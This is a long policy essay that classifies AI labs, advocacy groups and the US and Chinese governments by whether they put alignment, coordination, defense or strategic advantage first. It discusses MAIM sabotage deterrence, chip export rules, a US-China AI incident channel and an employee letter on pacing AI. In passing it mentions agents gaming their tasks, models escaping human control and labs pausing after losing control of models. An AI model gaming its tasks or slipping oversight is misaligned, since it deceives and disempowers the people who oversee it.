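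These aims conflict in places. Deterrence requires data centers that rivals can observe and disrupt, while nonproliferation requires developers to keep intruders out. A company might stop a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence, though few security teams would know how to achieve that balance deliberately. Competitiveness requires many more data centers, and rivals would struggle to tell from outside whether one is serving customers or training a superintelligence.

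Alignment research has a smaller place in the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues regard getting current models to follow instructions as a "tame" technical problem, with clear criteria for success. They worry more about steering a large population of rapidly improving AIs, a problem they don't expect technical work alone to solve.

### A treaty without signatures

Sabotage doesn't fit well in the category of defense, because being able to wreck a rival's data center doesn't make anyone's hospitals or power stations harder to attack. Nonproliferation fits better, but it mostly keeps AI away from attackers instead of protecting their targets.

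MAIM has more in common with coordination. If it works, each power limits its own development because it expects the other to enforce the limit, and a treaty would aim for the same result. The economist Thomas Schelling called it "tacit bargaining" when adversaries reach such an understanding without formally negotiating. But threats of sabotage don't create that understanding if China thinks any data center above a certain size is a bid for dominance and the United States thinks it is ordinary business.

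MAIM is closer to MIRI's draft treaty than it first appears. MIRI's coalition could also disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions failed, and Hendrycks and colleagues want some of the openness that MIRI's inspectors would provide. The main difference is that under a treaty, everyone would know in advance what they may not do. MAIM is best described as coordination without a treaty if rivals share a rough idea of the limits, and otherwise as neither coordination nor defense.

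### Would the threat work?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem. Spies can find a new data center, but they may miss a better algorithm that runs in an old one. They may also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and provoke a needless attack.

Events in 2026 strengthen this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly that AI was speeding up their AI research, the development that should alarm a rival most. China did not publicly threaten to sabotage either company, though it may have acted in secret or doubted their claims. Still, if MAIM already described the relationship between the United States and China, this would have been a natural time for a public threat.

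Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubted in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states could rely on such attacks to succeed. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of sabotage by software, supports his view. It destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI project might recover even faster if its staff kept copies of the model's weights elsewhere.

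Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because it mostly denies a state the gain instead of punishing the attempt. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, and that it would lose 30 if its project were sabotaged. The state should try for dominance unless sabotage has more than a 77 percent chance of succeeding (100/130). If it would instead lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack, a 9 percent chance of that attack would be enough to deter it. Rivals could threaten something worse than sabotage, but that would increase the danger of war, which Barnett and Scher already rate as high in their version of this scenario.

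One of the paper's own historical examples supports the same conclusion. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It decided against an attack despite having good intelligence and far greater military power, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to their critics that deterrence has always worked with imperfect intelligence and blurred limits, because a government doesn't need to be certain of an attack to fear one. They also think the alternatives are worse. This second reply is persuasive if no treaty is available, since MAIM requires less trust than a treaty does.

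MAIM would probably discourage a huge, openly declared national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants. It is much less useful against what has actually happened, with several private companies each improving their models slightly every few months. No single improvement is worth a war, so a rival may never find the right moment to act.

### Is there a race to win?

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, recommend different strategies, but both argue that the first state to control superintelligence could dominate the others. Other analysts doubt that crossing any single threshold first would matter so much.

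Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND argue in *The Real AI Race* (2025) that the United States and China are competing to build the best models, to use AI widely in their economies and armed forces, and to supply other countries with it. A lead in models does not guarantee a lead in the other two. If American AI made the firms that used it 30 percent more productive, but only a fifth of American firms used it, the average gain would be 6 percent. If a weaker Chinese model raised productivity by 20 percent and three-fifths of Chinese firms used it, the average gain would be 12 percent.

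Schmidt has moved towards this view. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI while China was putting ordinary AI to use. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would help its owner adopt it, so the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how quickly it would be adopted. The two sides disagree largely about how powerful the best AI will become. For models like today's, Kahl and Mitre have the better argument.

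In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, finds little evidence that the Chinese government has been racing to build superintelligence. He says its policies have mostly encouraged industry to apply AI. He also argues that many who promote the story of a race benefit from it. Companies can use it to resist regulation and ask for public support, and security agencies can use it to ask for money. He worries most that believing the story could make it come true.

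In the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, a government that might have held back will race if enough people convince it that its rival is certain to race.

The story does have some basis in fact. DeepSeek says it wants to build AI with general human abilities, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said the company was working towards superintelligence. Companies in both countries are plainly competing. It is much less clear that the Chinese state has a project like the one Aschenbrenner proposes for the United States, or that the winner of such a contest could keep its advantage.

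American officials differ on how close the contest is. Sacks told the labs that every month counts. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also wants American labs to keep their lead, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Both could be right, because Chinese labs can use American chips to build models that are close to American ones. But if chips are China's main weakness, a few months of caution at American labs matter less than control over who gets the chips.

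The story of an AI race with China can be true even if some people profit from it. Their other actions are a better test of whether they believe it. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was going to win the race, while his company was asking for permission to sell China better chips. His argument for the sales was that Chinese developers who rely on American chips are less of a threat than those who don't. But that argument would have served Nvidia's interests even if it were wrong.

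### What the strategists did next

Wang's record is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of racing. In January 2025, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win the AI war. In March, he co-wrote the warning against bids for dominance in the same week that the Defense Department announced a contract with Scale AI for military planning software. By the summer, he was running a lab at Meta whose stated aim is superintelligence.

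None of this contradicts the paper's wording, which also calls for competitiveness and is about bids by states. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a hurried project could lose control of its AI, a danger that doesn't depend on who owns the data center. Someone who had never worried about a race could easily have made the same career choices. Wang's choices are therefore little evidence that he prioritizes preventing one, and slight evidence that he doesn't.

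Hendrycks backed SB 1047 through the lobbying arm of his center. When critics said in 2024 that he stood to profit from the bill, he gave up his shares in the AI security company Gray Swan. This is decent evidence that he wanted binding rules for AI companies, though it doesn't directly show whether he would choose sabotage over a treaty.

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside his essays. The essays also advertised the fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the middle of 2025. It has invested heavily in companies that supply chips and electricity, which should do well if his forecast is right. The fund is good evidence that he believes the forecast, but not that he cares about an American victory, because an investor indifferent to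 who won could have made the same investments.

While still at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner sent its board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He says the company reprimanded him for it. OpenAI denies that it dismissed him for raising the issue. Sending the memo risked angering his employer and had no obvious commercial benefit, which supports his claim that he takes the theft of AI secrets seriously.

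### Chips for sale, chips for rent

The US government has spoken of dominance more openly than any of these writers. An executive order in January 2025 made it official policy to enhance America's "global AI dominance", and the administration titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*. Its decisions about China have been less consistent than these statements.

| Date | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
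| May 2025 | Announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Dropped the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to most of the world |
| July to August 2025 | Let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China | The government would get 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the stronger H200 to China | Case-by-case licenses, with 25 percent for the government |
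| September 2026 | Agreed with China on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to advanced chips | Licenses for data centers that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | Agreed with China on military AI | Humans should take part in decisions on major military action |

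The end of the AI Diffusion Rule mattered less than it sounds. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, notes that nobody ever enforced the rule. The bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

The H200 decision is harder to explain as the pursuit of a lead. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 10. If Chinese companies buy another 10, the American advantage immediately falls from 10:1 to 5:1, even if Nvidia makes extra chips to supply them (100 against 20). If the chips would otherwise have gone to American companies, it falls to 4.5:1 (90 against 20).

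The sale strengthens the American position only if dependence on Nvidia slows China's own chipmakers by more than this in later years.

That doesn't seem to be happening. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under license, but that Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to develop their own. The government's share of the revenue, Nvidia's lobbying and a wish for better trade relations explain the decision at least as well as strategy does.

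The remote-access rule fits the pursuit of a lead much better. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could rent them in a data center in, say, Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau filed the rule on November 16 and that it took effect on November 19. Data centers abroad now need a license to supply significant computing power from advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

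The rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States can report their shipments instead. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it was probably a decision by the whole administration, not just one department.

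The government accepted some strain on relations with China. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), China condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen to meet President Xi Jinping. If the government had put good relations first, it would probably have waited a week.

### The incident hotline

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two countries agreed to the system during Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral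 communication channel for AI incidents".

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

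A hotline can still be valuable. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they went on building nuclear weapons for decades. A hotline doesn't reduce anyone's lead, so even a government that cared only about dominance would want one, and agreeing to one is weak evidence that a government puts coordination first.

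Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at the September meeting because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent.

In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's appeal deserves the same caution as a similar appeal from a lab, because China is behind and common limits would hold it back less than they would the United States.

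The agreement on military AI, which Bessent announced on November 20, goes a little further than the hotline. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new agreement covers major military action in general. Bessent said the competition for supremacy would not affect the agreement, but he did not mention any way to check whether either side complies.

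### A means or an end?

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Bessent each present a lead in AI as a means to a different end. Amodei supports export controls largely because a longer lead would give researchers more time for alignment. Aschenbrenner would use a lead to bargain for an agreement that keeps others from building superintelligence, so for him it serves coordination as well as safety. Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

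Such claims are hard to test because a lead is useful for almost any purpose, including selfish ones. A better test is whether an actor would give up the lead if doing so would get it what it says it wants. If China offered a halt that American inspectors could verify, someone who wanted the lead for the sake of alignment should be very interested, while someone who wanted American supremacy would refuse or keep finding new faults with the inspections.

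Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to be competitive, but they don't seek supremacy. They expect a bid for monopoly to end in sabotage and would rather have rivals limit one another. Aschenbrenner comes closer to seeking supremacy, since he wants the United States to set the terms, though he also says what he would offer in return.

The US government is the strongest candidate for a separate category. It has tightened controls despite some damage to diplomatic relations, kept chips out of its talks with China on AI incidents, and rejected limits that might slow American companies. But the chip sales show that it will also give up some of its advantage for money or better trade relations, so it does not always put its lead first. No verifiable offer from China has yet forced it to choose between its lead and coordination.

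Strategic advantage should therefore count as a fourth class, but a small one, limited to actors who would keep the lead even if alignment were solved, defenses were strong and a reliable agreement were available. Describing any other actor as wanting a lead is incomplete until they say what the lead is for and what they would accept in exchange.

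## Where the classification breaks down

A fourth class for strategic advantage fits the US government and perhaps a few strategists. Meta is still hard to classify, because on the same day in July 2026 its chief executive and chief scientist took positions that are hard to reconcile.

### One company, two positions

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on July 28 Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. That same day, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies.

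An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures. The signers write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need a way to gain time for better security and oversight. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier. The signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

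Many of the signers are senior. They include Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. From Google, they include its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Leike, who once helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, also signed. Stan (2026) writes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including Sutskever's.

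The letter's signers want someone to build the tools for a slowdown, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they leave open who would use the tools and when. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nonetheless presented the letter as a demand to slow down. Wildeford, the forecaster who doubted that sabotage would work, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A campaigner at MIRI could support building these tools because a halt needs them too, and Amodei, who rejects a halt, did support it. It is therefore hard to tell from a signature which strategy a person puts first.

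The signers also disagree among themselves. In the personal comments published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Signing was easy at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed, but probably harder at Meta, so Zhao's signature is better evidence of his own views than most other signers' signatures are of theirs.

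OpenAI took two sides as a company. Four days before the letter, it had signed another one with Meta, Microsoft and Google, organized by Nvidia's Huang, in support of open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so each open model near the frontier reduces what a later slowdown could achieve. OpenAI's two positions are consistent only if open models stay well behind the best closed ones. That same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Axios says has reached frontier-level performance.

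The best way to classify a company is by the priorities of whoever controls the relevant decision. Zuckerberg decides what Meta builds and releases, so Meta's label should follow his priorities. Zhao's signature matters mainly as a sign of what might happen if Meta's researchers refused to follow him.

Governments are harder to classify. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China. China also divides responsibility among many bodies.

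### One act, several strategies

Three of the most popular measures in AI policy each have supporters with quite different aims.

| Act | Alignment | Coordination | Defense | Strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Thieves can't strip out a model's safeguards | Nobody can evade a limit by stealing a finished model | Criminals don't get the model | Rival states don't get the model |
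| Tracking chips | Careless developers struggle to train large models | Inspectors can check that states keep to a limit | Terrorists struggle to gather computing power | Rivals get fewer chips |
| Testing models | Researchers find hidden flaws | Developers can show that they stayed below a threshold | Hospitals and software companies learn what attacks to expect | Officials learn how close rivals are |

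Chip controls are the clearest case because people in Washington and Beijing read the same proposal differently. In his essay asking the industry to slow down, Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. He wanted tougher action against smugglers and against Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He argued that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same article, Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was also restricting China's computing power.

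Lee asks a good question. Amodei answers that democracies need a lead so they can use some of it for safety, but his answer would be more convincing if he were willing to relax the controls in return for effective inspections.

A measure that helps one strategy can hurt another. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, several people argued that American chip controls make AI less safe because they leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). If a proper test takes 5 units of computing power, a lab with 100 units uses 5 percent of its supply and a lab with 20 uses 25 percent. The arithmetic is right, although the argument is convenient for people who want more chips, and nothing would stop a lab from using the extra ones to train a bigger model.

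The US government's restrictions on models are just as ambiguous. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions kept strong hacking abilities away from criminals, which counts as defense, and away from China, which protects the US lead. They also slowed two American labs, although Trump insists that America must not slow down.

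### Same values, different classes

Ruth, Omar and Lena are invented advisers to the American government. All three think it would be equally terrible for people to lose control of AI and for a dictatorship to use AI to rule forever, and they want to minimize the combined chance of these disasters. They can advise the United States to keep its lead and spend about a year of it on alignment, or to sign a ten-year halt with China.

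They agree that the chance of disaster under the halt is 5 percent if China complies and 70 percent if it secretly cheats, but they disagree about two facts.

- Ruth thinks alignment needs about a year, so keeping the lead carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. She gives China a 70 percent chance of complying, which makes the risk of the halt 24.5 percent (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 70). She prefers to keep the lead.
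- Omar thinks alignment needs about ten years, so keeping the lead carries a 60 percent chance of disaster. He agrees with Ruth about China and prefers the halt.
- Lena agrees with Omar about alignment but gives China only a 10 percent chance of complying. For her the halt carries a risk of 63.5 percent, so she would reluctantly keep the lead.

Omar is coordination-first. Ruth and Lena look like supporters of strategic advantage, although neither cares about American power for its own sake. But Lena is much closer to Omar than to Ruth. She would change her mind if China's chance of complying rose above about 15 percent, and a modest improvement in inspections might raise it that far. Ruth would need to be more than 92 percent sure that China would comply.

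Anyone who treats the three classes as moral types will misjudge them all. Campaigners sometimes suspect that people who want a lead are nationalists, and those people sometimes suspect that campaigners don't mind a Chinese victory. Some of these suspicions are probably correct. But Lena's position shows that someone can want a lead and still fear the race as much as any campaigner.

The AI Futures Project already states its position in Omar's terms, with a different plan if China refuses a deal. Most actors don't say which facts would change their minds. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). He might be like Lena, or he might want to win regardless of what China would accept. Distrust is also mutual. People in Shanghai told Graylin they were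 willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would keep its word.

### China and the other side of the question

People who don't expect AI to escape human control have little reason to rank alignment, coordination and defense, and many people at leading Chinese labs seem not to expect it. Graylin found that the labs generally treat safety as legal compliance, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. They describe artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several.

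Chinese regulators have defined safety differently from most American labs. The word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials have more often used it to mean public safety and social stability. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said the working definition was security and control of information. A model that repeats forbidden political claims is unsafe under this definition, even if it does exactly what its user wants.

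In July, President Xi Jinping spoke at the conference for the first time and called for AI that is safe and controllable. Much of his speech was about sharing AI with poorer countries. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy and contributed to the same report as Graylin, thinks this emphasis on openness is an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

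Other governments resemble China in this respect. At the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva that month, most non-government groups ranked safety first in their submissions, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. A country with few chips and few AI engineers may reasonably worry more about being left out than about superintelligence.

Chinese views also appear to be changing. Paul Triolo, another contributor, describes a growing network of institutions that study and test frontier models, led on the technical side by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a danger. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work to stop agents from gaming their tasks, and limits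 on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. But an earlier issue, #24, described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference and left with different impressions. The most likely reason is that Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing research institutes, which have less influence over what gets built. Triolo himself finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would sometimes be testing competitors' models.

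There is little evidence about how Chinese labs behave, and much of what outsiders know about their priorities comes from private conversations. CAICT, a state-backed institute, runs safety tests, but companies choose whether to register, and it publishes most results without naming the models, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments (China Daily), but nobody has publicly scored them as Wang and colleagues scored the American ones. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law adds no new legal requirements (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

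Chip shortages make Chinese labs' conduct even harder to interpret. These labs still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they get access to through partners abroad. If a lab releases a model in stages or three months late, it may be acting cautiously, or it may not have enough chips to serve everyone. American labs can also run short of chips, but Chinese labs face shortages nearly all the time.

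The Chinese government's dealings with Washington don't do much to settle its classification either. The September summit produced an agreement on military crisis communications as well as the AI channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). China has also adopted export controls on AI, which could keep dangerous models from spreading or keep valuable ones at home.

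The best guess, held with low confidence, is that the Chinese government puts economic development and domestic control first, and that the leading Chinese labs put growth first within the government's limits. People outside China know of no large sacrifice that a leading Chinese lab has made for alignment, but they are poorly placed to see one.

### First among the safety strategies

The label "alignment-first" ranks alignment against coordination and defense, but not against revenue. Suppose a lab spends 85 units on building and selling models, 10 on alignment, 3 on policy and 2 on defense. The label is correct, because two-thirds of the safety budget goes to alignment. In a bad year, the lab has to cut 10 units and takes 8 of them from the safety budget. It still puts alignment first among the safety strategies, but it has put revenue ahead of all of them.

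OpenAI's release of Astra in September is close to a real example. OpenAI had a reason to wait under each of the three aims, because alignment was unfinished, the labs had not agreed on a common limit, and defenders had had only about a week to prepare.

OpenAI could reply that its safeguards were good enough, so safety and growth didn't conflict, and outsiders can't rule this out. The conflict would be clearer if a lab judged a model unsafe by its own standards and sold it anyway, but no frontier lab has admitted to doing that. Anthropic did the opposite in November, when it held back new frontier models because its misuse filters were inadequate.

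The pressure to grow comes from shareholders, lenders and employees whose savings are in company stock, as well as from executives. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A chief executive who stopped for a year would have to explain the decision to all three groups. Some executives probably care more about safety than their companies' conduct suggests, but a classification of companies has to be based on what they do.

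### All the actors in one table

Confidence in the table is high where the classification explains the actor's conduct clearly better than rival explanations do, and low where the rivals explain it about as well or there is little conduct to judge.

| Actor | Stated priority | Priority suggested by conduct | Confidence | Evidence that would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment, with pacing to gain time | Alignment, within limits set by the lead over China | Medium | Racing on with the lead almost gone and alignment unsolved |
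| OpenAI | Alignment, with international coordination | Products, with costly pauses after losing control of models | Medium | Naming a capability threshold and staying below it while rivals decide |
| Google DeepMind | Alignment in its research, coordination in Hassabis's speeches | Unclear | Low | A long delay for safety, or lobbying for strict federal limits |
| Meta | Wide access to powerful AI | Catching up with the leaders | Medium | Holding back a model although rivals had released its equal |
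| SpaceXAI | Coordination, and AI that seeks the truth | Catching up with the leaders | High | Accepting a delay or a binding limit |
| Nvidia | Defense and American leadership through open models | Chip sales | Medium | Supporting controls that reduce its sales |
| MIRI | Coordination | Coordination | High | Opposing a halt that states could verify |
| ControlAI | Coordination, starting with national bans | Coordination | High | Accepting company promises in place of a ban |
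| PauseAI | Coordination | Coordination | Medium | Opposing development that researchers had shown to be safe |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban | A permanent ban | High | Accepting any general-purpose AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Coordination, with public consent | Coordination | Medium | Dropping its demand for a ban because companies had improved |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban, and public control of AI | Too little at stake to judge | Low | Keeping the bill when it would lose them votes |
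| AI Futures Project | Coordination, or a slow race if China refuses | Coordination | Medium | Rejecting a verifiable deal that China had accepted |
| Buterin | Defense without central control | Defense | Medium | Backing a central authority for the sake of stronger defense |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Resilience | Too little conduct to judge | Low | Their advice if AI began to escape human control |
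| Aschenbrenner | An American lead, then a deal | Belief in his forecast, but no clear priority | Low | His response to an early, verifiable offer from China |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Different for each author | Low | Preferring sabotage to a treaty that inspectors could enforce |
| US government | American dominance | Strategic advantage, with exceptions for trade | Medium | Accepting a limit on American labs in return for one on Chinese labs |
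| Chinese government | Openness, cooperation and security | Development and domestic control | Low | Making a lab stop because of the risk of losing control |
| Leading Chinese labs | Capable models, many of them open | Growth within the rules | Low | A costly delay that no rule or chip shortage explains |

Three of the four high ratings go to small campaign groups. A group with fifteen employees and one purpose is easy to classify. It is harder to classify a company that sells products, lobbies, does research and works for the military, because its activities give evidence for almost any conclusion. The actors with the most power over what happens are mostly the hardest to classify.

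### Weights or conditions

One way to repair the classification is to replace each label with a set of weights that add up to 100. Another is to use a list of commitments in the form "if this happens, then we will do that". Anthropic is a good test of both because it has said and done so much.

An observer might weight Anthropic's priorities as 60% alignment, 25% coordination and 15% defense. These weights are more accurate than a single label because they show that the company works on all three. They can also show gradual change. If the weight for coordination was 10% in 2024, when Anthropic asked governments for little more than transparency, it has since more than doubled, which the label "alignment-first" doesn't show.

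Nobody knows the right weights. Someone who counts the staff Anthropic moved in November will put most of the weight on alignment and security, while someone who reads Amodei's recent essays will put much more on coordination. Small differences in the weights can also reverse a prediction. Suppose China offers a verified halt that would fully achieve coordination but rule out half of all alignment research. With the weights above, the offer scores 25 for coordination and −30 for alignment, so Anthropic should refuse. With weights of 55, 30 and 15, it scores 30 and −27.5, so Anthropic should accept.

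A profile also leaves out how much total effort goes into the three aims. If Anthropic halved its spending on all three and used the money for new products, its weights would stay the same. Adding a fourth weight for growth would fix this, but outsiders would then have to guess that weight too.

The list of conditions for Anthropic might look like this:

- If its misuse filters are not good enough, it holds back new frontier models from general release.
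- If it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for capabilities research.
- If other countries slowed down too, it would support trying to slow down.
- If it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would stop.

The predictions in this list are clearer than those in the profile, and they can turn out to be wrong. An embedded evaluator could check whether Anthropic waited the full 14 days. Nobody can check the last condition in the same way, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, but an observer can still use it to decide what to ask them.

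A list of conditions doesn't show where most of Anthropic's people and money go in an ordinary year, and comparing twenty actors by their lists would take a long time. An actor can also fill its list with conditions it expects never to arise, or rewrite the list, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its firm promise to pause.

For the most powerful actors, the list is still the better way to fix the classification, because a few decisions made under unusual pressure may matter more than years of ordinary spending. The list also makes omissions easy to find. For example, it has no entry for what Anthropic would do if solving alignment took longer than its lead over competitors allowed.
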